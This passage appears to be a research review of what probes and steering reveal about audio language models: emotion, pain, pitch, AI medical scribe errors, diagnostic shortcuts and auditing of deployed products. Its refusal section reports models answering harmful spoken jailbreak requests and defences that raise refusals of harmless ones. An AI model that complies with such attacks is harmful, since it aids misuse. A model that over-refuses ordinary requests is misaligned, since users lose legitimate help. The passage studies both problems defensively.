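| Phi-4-multimodal, CREMA-D | 27.9% | 35.4% | 72.2% |
| Phi-4-multimodal, VESUS | 25.9% | 28.6% | 56.6% |

Qwen2-Audio's main problem on CREMA-D is how it chooses between the options, since its four scores already contain most of the information a classifier needs. In Phi-4-multimodal, most of that information never reaches the scores.

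A biased choice is fairly easy to correct. Suppose a model gives "neutral" an average probability of 0.7 and each of the other three emotions 0.1. For one recording, it gives neutral 0.5, angry 0.3, and happy and sad 0.1 each. Dividing each probability by its average gives 0.71 for neutral, 3 for angry and 1 for the others, so the answer changes to "angry". Peng and Nuchged applied this correction while the models were answering, without using any emotion labels. Accuracy rose in all ten conditions, by 1.0 to 13.9 percentage points. However, the method assumes that the four emotions are about equally common, as they were in these collections. If most callers to a helpline are neutral, the correction would make the model report too much anger.

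To test whether the model uses emotion information that doesn't reach the option scores, they used pairs of recordings with the same speaker and words but different emotions. In each test, they replaced one recording's activation along four directions with the other's. Replacing directions that determine the option scores changed the answer more often than replacing four random directions, by 1.8 to 36.3 percentage points. For four directions outside this set that were informative about emotion, the difference was never more than 2.1 points. So the model barely uses the emotion information in those four directions, though it could still use information spread over many more directions outside the set.

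These results also contradict some of the conclusions in *Represented but Ignored*. A classifier on the final vector of Phi-4-multimodal's language model identified emotion correctly 72.2% of the time on CREMA-D, where the sentences are the same for every emotion. The language model receives sound only through the projector, so the emotion information must have passed through it. The study had concluded that this information was lost before the language model, because a probe on the projector output did no better than one on an untrained network. That probe used an average over time and could not detect the information in the form it took there.

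The conclusion that Qwen2.5-Omni partly misreads emotion on VESUS has a similar problem. The logit lens detected little there, but the classifier reached 62.9%. The lens detects only information already expressed in terms of the answer words. The case for underuse is therefore stronger than the first study suggested, though both studies come from the same two researchers and use some of the same models and recordings.

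### Speaking style in three models

Koduru and colleagues used recordings of four people saying the same sentences in seven styles, including happy, sad, laughing and whispering. They tested each probe on a speaker it had not been trained on.

They also measured whether a model's description of the tone depends on the words or the delivery. Normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0 if knowing one thing says nothing about another and 1 if it determines it. The content share is

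NMI(answer, words) / [NMI(answer, words) + NMI(answer, style)]

For Qwen2-Audio this is 0.2335 / (0.2335 + 0.0056), or 0.98. The measure is biased towards the words because there are far more sentences than styles, so Koduru and colleagues repeated the measurement with the sentences sorted into seven groups.

| | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, best encoder layer | 82.0% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
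| Probe, last decoder layer | 78.7% | 73.6% | 59.5% |
| Correct descriptions | 19.7% | 53.7% | 22.6% |
| Content share | 0.98 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| Content share, seven groups | 0.79 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Qwen2-Audio keeps more information about style in its last layer than Qwen2.5-Omni does, but uses far less of it. How much a probe can decode near the output therefore doesn't predict how well the model will answer.

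The two Qwen models clearly differ on both versions of the content share. Chroma-4B is harder to classify. Koduru and colleagues call it content-driven, and it described "Go to hell!" as angry in all seven styles, including whispering and laughing. But with seven groups of sentences, its answers depended more on style than on content.

The scoring explains part of the gap between probes and answers. The probe chose from seven labels it had learned, while the models described the tone in their own words and software searched those descriptions for keywords. No keyword stood for "enunciated", one of the seven styles. Qwen2.5-Omni described one sad recording as "sleepy", which was counted as wrong although it fits slow, quiet speech.

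Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's advantage to its being trained to generate speech as well as text. That is plausible, but the model also differs from Qwen2-Audio in its projector and language model. Chroma-4B was also trained to generate speech, and its descriptions were hardly better than Qwen2-Audio's.

### Pain and gradual changes in sound

*Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (Li, Dong and Vesal, 2026) tested seven audio language models on recordings of 51 people, most of whom had a hand in ice-cold water. The speakers read sentences unrelated to pain and said aloud how much pain they felt. The models distinguished pain from little or no pain with 89% to 99.7% accuracy, averaged over the two classes, when the speakers stated their rating, but scored 48% to 50%, which is chance, on the unrelated sentences.

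In Qwen2.5-Omni, a probe on the first encoder block detected pain in the unrelated sentences with 74.1% accuracy for new speakers. That accuracy fell steadily through the rest of the encoder and the language model. On the spoken ratings, accuracy rose to nearly 100% within the encoder and stayed there. The encoder thus makes the words easier to decode while making the traces of pain in the voice harder to decode.

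Li and colleagues also gave the models two versions of a recording that differed strongly in one acoustic property. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the higher-pitched version every time and the louder one 96% of the time, but it could not use such differences to detect pain. Qwen2.5-Omni chose the higher-pitched version only 60% of the time, although its final layers still encoded pitch with an R² of about 0.5. So Qwen2.5-Omni seems to lose information about pain but keep pitch information that it fails to use.

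Adding measurements such as loudness and pitch to the prompt as text raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 52.4% to 82.2% when it had to choose which of two recordings by the same speaker showed more pain. The gain was 32 points in a version of the task that also included the transcript. With the measurements alone and no audio, accuracy was 89.4%. The model can evidently reason from a description of the voice, but it does not get an equally usable description from the audio itself. Gains were much smaller when the model had to rate severity in three classes.

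Ryu and Yanaka (2026), in *VocalGrad*, tested models on a task that doesn't require interpreting a voice. They made 21,600 clips in which one of nine properties, such as pitch, volume or background noise, increases or decreases over time, and asked models which way it changed. People were right 94.4% of the time on a sample of the clips, while five models averaged between 50.0% and 51.8%. Replacing speech with pure tones helped a little in some cases, but no model exceeded 65% on any property, so distraction by the words can't fully explain the low scores.

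Linear probes on the four open models revealed two patterns. Changes in volume, noise and roughness (a coarse, grainy distortion) were almost perfectly decodable even after the last layer. Changes in pitch, speed and the remaining properties became harder to decode on the way. Ryu and Yanaka checked this by retraining Kimi-Audio separately for each property:

| Part retrained | Noise | Volume | Pitch |
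|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer only | 98.6% | 88.2% | 57.0% |
| All linear layers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.7% |

This is better evidence than a probe alone. For noise and volume, the original layers already provided the necessary information, but the output layer had not learned to turn it into "increase" or "decrease". For pitch, the earlier layers also had to change.

### Lost or ignored?

The studies disagree about whether the problem is that information about the voice fades before the model answers. Peng and Nuchged find that emotion usually survives to the answer position, while Li and colleagues find that information about pain fades long before that. Koduru and colleagues find that speaking style persists in one model and fades in two others. VocalGrad finds both persistence and fading within the same models.

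Some of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the properties being tested. Actors who play anger exaggerate it, whereas the traces of pain in a read sentence are slight. Ryu and Yanaka hypothesize that information about volume survives because a short stretch of sound is enough to measure it, while detecting a change of speed requires comparing distant parts of the recording.

The position of the probe matters too. Li and colleagues read the language model's activations at the audio positions, after an instruction that only told the model to listen carefully. Peng and Nuchged read the position where the model was about to name an emotion. Attention could have moved the relevant information to that position, leaving less of it at the audio positions, and a model might not collect information about pain unless prompted to. Running the pain probe at the answer position, after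 a question about pain, would test this. Ryu and Yanaka probed both positions and found that pitch and speed became less decodable at both, so they have stronger evidence that some information fades rather than moves.

### Do these models behave like a transcript reader?

A cascade is a system in which a speech recogniser writes a transcript and a text model answers from it. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, proposes that audio language models should behave like cascades on tasks where the transcript already contains everything relevant. In the notation of information theory, with audio A, transcript T and correct answer Y, these are tasks for which

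I(A; Y | T) ≈ 0

The hypothesis implies that the audio adds almost no information about the answer beyond what the transcript provides. It predicts that both systems will give the same answers to individual questions, including the same wrong ones. Equal accuracy would not be enough to confirm this, since two systems can make the same number of errors on different questions.

Billa compared each of three open audio language models with a cascade in which Whisper transcribes the speech and the audio model's underlying language model reads the transcript. Using the same language model matters because two text models can disagree even when they read the same words. He measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for identical answers. Ultravox reached 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on common-sense questions and 0.75 on whether a review is positive. When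 both systems chose the wrong news topic, they chose the same one 96% of the time.

Qwen2-Audio behaved less like its cascade, with κ between 0.54 and 0.85 on these tasks. Agreement was lower for emotion in television dialogue, at 0.52 for Ultravox and 0.30 for Qwen2-Audio. Ultravox named the emotion correctly 39.8% of the time and Qwen2-Audio 43.6%, but a cascade with a stronger text model that never received the audio reached 51.8%, so the disagreement did not come from better use of the voice.

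The logit lens shows words of the transcript appearing inside the models. At layer 31 of Ultravox, 34% of the word pieces the lens produced at the audio positions were in the correct transcript. Billa gave this rough text to a separate copy of the same language model. On news topics, its answers matched Ultravox's almost perfectly (κ = 0.94), since a few keywords are enough to recognise a topic. For reviews, κ was only 0.14, so either Ultravox uses more than this text or the lens misses some of the text.

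Billa then used linear erasure to test whether the models depend on their internal text. He removed directions at nine layers at once, including while the models generated their answers.

| Information erased | Ultravox: reviews | Ultravox: emotion | Qwen2-Audio: reviews | Qwen2-Audio: emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1% | 40.8% | 83.0% | 43.5% |
| Text (159 directions) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
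| Pitch and energy (2 directions) | 70.4% | 37.7% | 79.1% | 25.5% |
| Random (159 directions) | 84.6% | 18.9% | 79.5% | 19.1% |

The text directions are causally necessary, as he concludes, but the scores of zero suggest that the erasure did more than remove the transcript. Reviews are either positive or negative, so a model that had no information from the recording but could still answer would be right about half the time. At 0%, the model must have stopped giving valid answers, perhaps because it uses the same directions to read the question or write a word. Applying the same erasure while the model answers a written question would show whether the damage is specific to speech.

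The results for pitch and energy are also hard to interpret. Erasing pitch and energy information lowered Qwen2-Audio's emotion score by 18 points, which Billa takes as a sign that the model partly uses acoustic information. Erasing random directions lowered the score even more, but that test removed many more directions, so a comparison with two random directions would be fairer.

The hypothesis fits tasks that depend on the words, at least for Ultravox, but it doesn't describe everything these models do. In Koduru and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-Omni identified whispering correctly 93.9% of the time, even though an ordinary transcript doesn't show whether a sentence was whispered or shouted.

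### Where the answer gets its information

Yang and colleagues examined how information about a sound moves through the language model. They gave three models prompts ending in phrases such as "The speaker's gender is" and applied the logit lens to the last word, where the model has to produce the answer. The models had to identify the speaker's gender, language or emotion, or the animal making a sound.

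The model could collect the information at the word "gender" and pass it on to "is", the last word, or it could fetch it directly from the audio at "is". Yang and colleagues blocked attention to the audio at the last word only, leaving the other words free to use it. In most cases accuracy dropped markedly, so the models rely heavily on reading the audio when they answer. They suggest that this is why such models struggle with questions that require several steps, such as identifying an animal and then recalling a fact about it, because the prompt doesn't include a separate step for naming the animal.

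They also compared correct and incorrect answers. For correct answers, the share of recordings for which the logit lens ranked the right label first rose in later layers. For incorrect answers, it peaked at a middle layer and then fell. Part of this contrast is inevitable, because the last layer's top label is the model's answer, so the share must end at 100% for correct answers and 0% for incorrect ones. The middle peak is more informative, because it means that for some recordings the right label ranked first before later layers replaced it.

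In the direction-swapping experiment on Qwen2-Audio with CREMA-D, emotion information outside the directions for the answer options affected the answer most at layer 20, and even there it rarely changed which option the model chose. The answer directions had more effect in layers closer to the output. One explanation is that the model gradually moves information into the directions for particular words, and whatever it has not moved by the last layers has little influence. Peng and Nuchged found this pattern in one model on one dataset and treat it as something to test elsewhere.

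If later layers discard useful information, strengthening the earlier signal might help. Yang and colleagues tried this on DeSTA2, the model with the lowest score for recognising animals. They used 100 recordings to find the layer where the right label was most often in the lead among wrong answers. For 400 other recordings, they took the activation from that layer, multiplied it by a factor λ and added it five layers later:

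h′(l + 5) = h(l + 5) + λh(l)

With λ = 1.25, accuracy improved by 16.3% relative to the original model, and choosing the layer this way worked better than choosing one at random. But DeSTA2's average accuracy on animals was only 18.7%, so the gain was probably about three percentage points. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this on the weakest combination of model and property. The result doesn't show whether the same change would help a model that already recognises most sounds, or whether it would make other answers worse.

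## Do the findings help to make deployed voice systems safe and reliable?

Nearly all the findings so far come from open models and research recordings. A finding must hold for the deployed model, and for speakers, languages and recording conditions outside the study, before a hospital or phone company can rely on it. Someone also needs enough access to examine the deployed model, and a way to use problems found in its activations to improve its output.

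### Errors in medical notes

An AI scribe records a medical consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical notes. Cullen (2026) reports in *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* that more than 40% of Australian doctors now use one.

Before the Canadian province of Ontario approved 20 AI scribes for its health services, evaluators checked the notes each produced from two simulated consultations. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), nine of the 20 scribes invented information, such as "no masses found" when nobody had mentioned masses. Twelve recorded a different drug than the doctor prescribed, and 17 left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

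In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations, none with real patients, through three commercial scribes. Language models searched the 565 resulting notes for errors, and a panel of models instructed to refute each candidate error rejected about nine in ten. Still, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error that the panel had not rejected. Two of the scribes added physical examinations to notes of telephone calls. In another case, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

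The rate depends heavily on how strict the panel is. On a sample of the notes, the panel accepted 9.3% of the candidate errors under strict instructions and 79.0% under lenient ones. A physician co-author confirmed 20 of 21 accepted errors, and an independent clinician confirmed 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be genuine errors. The strict figure is therefore probably too low, unless clinicians tend to agree with whatever someone flags. On the other hand, the scribes had no access to patient records, which might have prevented some mistakes. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

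Many of these errors have causes other than speech recognition. One scribe received written transcripts instead of audio, and 21.3% of its notes still contained an error, which a better audio encoder could not have prevented. The two scribes that received audio had errors in 40.4% and 42.3% of their notes. Some of these look like speech recognition errors, such as a note that replaced the skin cream Cetraben with the antihistamine cetirizine. But the products also differ in other ways, so the gap in error rates doesn't measure how many errors come from the audio.

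There is less evidence about harm to real patients. The patient body Healthwatch England collected 44 personal accounts for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). In one, a scribe's summary contained a wrong diagnosis. The patient, who worked in healthcare, noticed it and eventually had it corrected, but called the experience very traumatising. Healthwatch England considers it unclear whether scribes make more errors than clinicians. Fox and colleagues cite one comparison, by a company that sells a scribe, in which 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes on the same consultations contained invented content. England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body is investigating the risks to patients and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027, according to Bird & Bird's *AI scribes in the NHS from compliance questions to formal investigation*.

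### When a classifier learns the room

Researchers also train classifiers to detect illness from speech. If patients and healthy volunteers made their recordings in different rooms, a classifier can learn to recognize the room rather than the illness, much as detectors of synthetic speech learned to rely on the length of silences. Using different speakers for training and testing doesn't prevent this.

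Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise*, looked for such shortcuts by withholding the speech. They trained classifiers on the first second of each recording, on only the parts without speech, or on the whole recording, and tested them on other speakers. The table gives their results with wav2vec 2.0 vectors as F1 scores averaged across classes, weighted by class size.

| Collection | Classifier's task | First second | Parts without speech | Whole recording |
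|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired control of the speech muscles) | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The UCLASS result shows that the vectors carry information about the recording site even when nobody is speaking. The evidence that classifiers base diagnoses on such information is more mixed. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so holding out a fifth of them for testing puts three people in the test set. In DAIC-WOZ, about three quarters of the participants are not depressed, and a classifier that labelled everyone "not depressed" would score about 0.66. The equal scores of 0.74 may therefore mean that the classifier learned little from any of the inputs. For Parkinson's disease, the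 classifiers did better with the whole recording, as expected if they use speech.

Jouaiti and Ma also computed Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the measurements that went into it. In TORGO, measurements of loudness were the most important. Dysarthria affects loudness, but so do the distance to the microphone and the recording level. When Jouaiti and Ma equalised the loudness of the recordings, F1 was 0.83, compared with 0.82 before, and other measurements became the most important. So the classifier didn't need loudness to perform as well, but the test did not establish whether the other measurements reflected dysarthria.

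*Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025) found that including silent stretches raised the AUC by 10% to 15% in a two-way classification, probably because pauses reflect hesitation and difficulty finding words. However, one version of the classifier did about as well on the interviewer's speech alone as on both voices. Interviewers may speak differently to someone who is visibly struggling, and a classifier that depends on this could fail with another interviewer.

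Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Beyond Decodability: Do Acoustic Factors Drive Predictions in Speech-Based Alzheimer's Assessment?*, changing the recording conditions while keeping the speaker and the words the same. They trained linear classifiers on HuBERT's layers, using recordings of 166 people with and without Alzheimer's disease describing a picture. The best classifier, at layer 12, was right 87% of the time, averaged over the two groups. A linear probe could also predict how noisy the whole recording was, with an R² of about 0.8, although noise did not differ significantly between the groups.

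They then added noise or artificial echo to the recordings and counted how often the diagnosis changed. The difference was largest at the first layer, where noise changed the diagnosis for 51% of the recordings and echo for only 8%. They also computed the average shift that the loudest noise caused in the activations at layer 9 and added it to the activations of the original recordings. This changed 42% of the diagnoses at layer 12, and subtracting the shift moved the classifier's score in the opposite direction.

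Noise can therefore change a diagnosis even when patients' recordings are no noisier than other people's. This doesn't show that the classifier used noise to separate the original groups, since noise levels hardly differed between them and would have been of little use. Some diagnoses may also have changed because the added noise damaged the recordings. The loudest added noise was as strong as the speech, and even the mildest was far louder than the noise in the average recording.

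Erasing one direction for noise is unlikely to solve the problem. The effect on the score varied with the type of disturbance, its strength and whether the recording contained speech, and Kopar and colleagues conclude that the sensitivity is spread over many directions. The test with added noise may be more useful in practice than the probe, because anyone who can submit recordings to a diagnostic product can run it without access to activations.

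The test with added noise used only English recordings, and an intervention's effect can change with the language. For example, steering that reduced Whisper's invented text damaged Chinese transcripts far more than English ones.

### Does a finding carry over to another model?

Kopar and colleagues found similar effects in wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM. In all three models, the effects for 71 people held out until the end closely matched those for the original 166. So sensitivity to noise seems to be a general problem for such classifiers, at least on this collection.

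Findings about which layers hold useful information transfer less well between models. In *Exploring ASR-Based Wav2Vec2 for Automated Speech Disorder Assessment*, Nguyen, Fredouille and colleagues (2024) compared four French versions of wav2vec 2.0, trained on about 1,000, 3,000, 7,000 and 14,000 hours of speech. They further trained each version to transcribe French, then used its layers to predict experts' ratings of speech by people with head and neck cancer. Layers from the eighth onwards were generally useful, but the 14,000-hour version behaved differently from the others between layers 9 and 16.

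More training data also didn't guarantee better predictions. Without the transcription training, the mean squared error for intelligibility, rated from 0 to 10, was 1.65 for the 3,000-hour version and 3.25 for the 14,000-hour version. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the 14,000-hour version did worse because its extra data included French from Niger and Mali, while the patients spoke the French of mainland France. They did not test this explanation, and the errors were measured on only 27 patients.

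All four versions have the same architecture, so knowing that a product contains wav2vec 2.0 would not be enough to choose a layer to monitor. Choosing a layer is harder when the architecture also changes, as it does between Whisper's large-v3 and turbo versions.

### Detecting an error without being able to correct it

Even if a probe reliably detects that a model is about to make a mistake, correcting the mistake is a separate problem. The most detailed comparison of ways to correct mistakes concerns text. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave the language model Qwen 2.5 7B 400 written patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model recognised 65 of the hazards (45%), although a linear probe on its layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

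The gap between these numbers is partly due to the scoring. Software searched the model's answers for keywords and missed some valid warnings. A better version raised the share of hazards counted as recognised from 45% to 73%. The probe may also have relied on the source of each case, because a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patients' messages. A probe that recognised only the source would reach an AUC of about 0.83.

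Basu and colleagues then tried to make the models act on this information. The table shows how many missed hazards each intervention corrected and how many correct detections it undid. Concept steering used a different model, Steerling-8B, which has a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can switch on or off. Besides concept steering and sparse autoencoder features, the table includes two methods that push Qwen's activations from those typical of missed hazards towards those typical of recognised ones.

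| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Patching at layer 22, strong | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, moderate | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering at layer 23, strong | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best method still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Concept steering was no better than switching off random concepts, which corrected 26 of 85. The sparse autoencoder found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but changing the top 20 had no effect on any answer. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. The autoencoder may also have been poor, since it used about 1,455 features at a time and was trained on only 400 cases. Even the best result needs a further check on harmless cases, which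 the counts leave out, because a model that called everything urgent would correct every miss.

The study doesn't show that interventions will fail in audio models. Retraining three groups of attention heads greatly reduced the text that Whisper produces from noise, and correcting for a bias towards certain answers helped audio language models to name emotions. Both corrections are simple, however, because the first only has to make the model write nothing and the second only shifts the balance between four options. Correcting an AI scribe that writes "cetirizine" for "Cetraben" is harder, because detecting the error doesn't reveal which medicine the doctor named.

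Basu and colleagues propose using the probe as a monitor that refers doubtful cases to a person. This approach would suit transcription, since a doctor could replay the few seconds behind a flagged word. Whether the approach saves time depends on the number of false alarms, which was high in the most realistic test of a hallucination detector for Whisper.

### Refusing harmful spoken requests

Refusal is also a simple correction, because the model can respond to very different harmful requests in much the same way. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, Foo and Lee (2026) found that refusal in five such models depended mainly on the text model they were built on, not on the tested audio interface.

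*AEGIS* (Liao, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examines harmful spoken requests that audio language models answered when they should have refused. Linear probes on the middle and late layers could still distinguish these requests from harmless ones, so the models contained information about the risk, but the words that typically begin a refusal remained very improbable.

Their defence, AEGIS, connects the two. A small network reads the activation h at a middle layer and computes a risk score between 0 and 1:

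g = σ(f(h))

If g exceeds a threshold, small trained additions to the later layers change the activations there:

h′ = h + αgB(A(h))

The learned matrices A and B make a refusal more likely, and α sets the strength of their effect. The software raises α until the model refuses. The original model answers requests with a low risk score.

AEGIS reduced the average share of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% across six models and three sets of harmful requests. The share was 2.6% when the training data excluded the set used for testing. The table compares defences for Qwen2-Audio under this stricter condition. Its last column shows the increase, in percentage points, in the share of harmless requests the model refused.

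| Defence | Unsafe, AJailBench | Unsafe, JALMBench | Unsafe, SACRED-Bench | Extra refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.55% | 16.70% | 42.45% | – |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 9.73% | 26.96% | 33.94% | 12.0 |
| Transcribing the request with Whisper first | 12.15% | 31.09% | 3.17% | 1.4 |
| AEGIS without the risk score (always active) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 21.9 |
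| AEGIS | 0.80% | 0.80% | 0.00% | 5.3 |

The comparison with the always-active version is the best evidence that reading the internal signal helps. Both versions prevent nearly all unsafe answers, but the version that uses the risk score causes about a quarter as many extra refusals.

With training on all three sets, AEGIS raised refusals of harmless requests by 6.3 percentage points on average, and by 10.4 for Gemma 4 E4B, which had refused 10.8% before. The test uses harmless requests designed to provoke unnecessary refusals, so the increase for everyday requests may be smaller. However, the harmless test requests were all synthetic speech. The harmful recordings included distorted audio and conversations between several speakers, while the harmless training examples were ordinary requests read by a synthetic voice. The risk score may therefore respond partly to unusual sound, and people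 with background noise or someone else talking nearby might get more refusals than in the test. Testing harmless requests with the same distortions would show whether this happens. Liao and colleagues also did not test AEGIS against attackers who know about it and adapt to it.

AEGIS needs harmful recordings for training, and these are harder to collect than harmful text. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) avoids a similar need in models that take images and video. It uses text prompts alone to find a direction associated with refusal, then uses that direction to strengthen refusals of harmful images.

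At first this caused many false alarms. At one layer of Gemma 3, the model refused 96.4% of the safe images, because activations for any image already pointed towards refusal, whatever the image showed. D'Incà and colleagues estimated this shared part by averaging the activations for randomly coloured pictures, which have no meaning, and subtracted it before judging the risk. This separated safe and unsafe images much better. The final method leaves activations unchanged when they point away from refusal. On a video test, it raised Qwen3-VL's refusal rate by 59.4 percentage points.

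D'Incà and colleagues did not test audio. Foo and Lee's result makes it plausible that a direction learned from text would also work for spoken requests, but speech may have its own shared component that needs subtracting. Researchers would have to find a neutral sound to use in place of the coloured pictures. Silence or noise may not work, because Whisper encoders can respond to both as if they contained words.

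### What outsiders can examine in a product

Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering all require access to a model's activations, so researchers mostly use them on models that anyone can download, such as Whisper and Qwen2-Audio. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS also requires this access. A company could therefore add AEGIS to its own product, but a customer could not. In their study of pain in the voice, Li and colleagues could examine the internals of Qwen2.5-Omni but only the answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

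Some methods don't need access to a model's internals. Wu, Bell and Rajan silenced parts of recordings to explain transcripts from Google's speech recogniser, and the test with added noise works the same way. Such tests can show which sounds affect the output, but not whether "cetirizine" came from the recogniser or from the language model that wrote the note, unless the product also displays its transcript.

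An open model is an imperfect substitute for a product, even one based on it, because further training can change important behaviour. For example, the Malay version of Whisper wrote less text over noise than the original but also missed more real phrases.

Official checks of AI scribes have so far looked at little more than sample outputs and documents. In Ontario, note accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score, while a presence in the province counted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a scribe could score zero on it and still be approved. The companies produced the test notes themselves and signed a statement that they had not edited the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario recommends live demonstrations and points to England, where guidance from April 2025 told health services to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices. Yet Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI scribes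 are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* that 27 scribes were in use and none was regulated as a medical device. Either services had not followed the guidance or the two sources define regulation differently.

Regulators would need to require more than explanations from companies. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to detect malfunctions, and Basu and colleagues argue that regulators should ask for evidence that an interpretability tool helps people find and correct errors. This evidence would also have to be tied to a particular version of the product. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three scribes they tested, so they could only record the test dates, in June and August 2026. If a company has changed its model since then, its customers cannot tell whether the results still apply.
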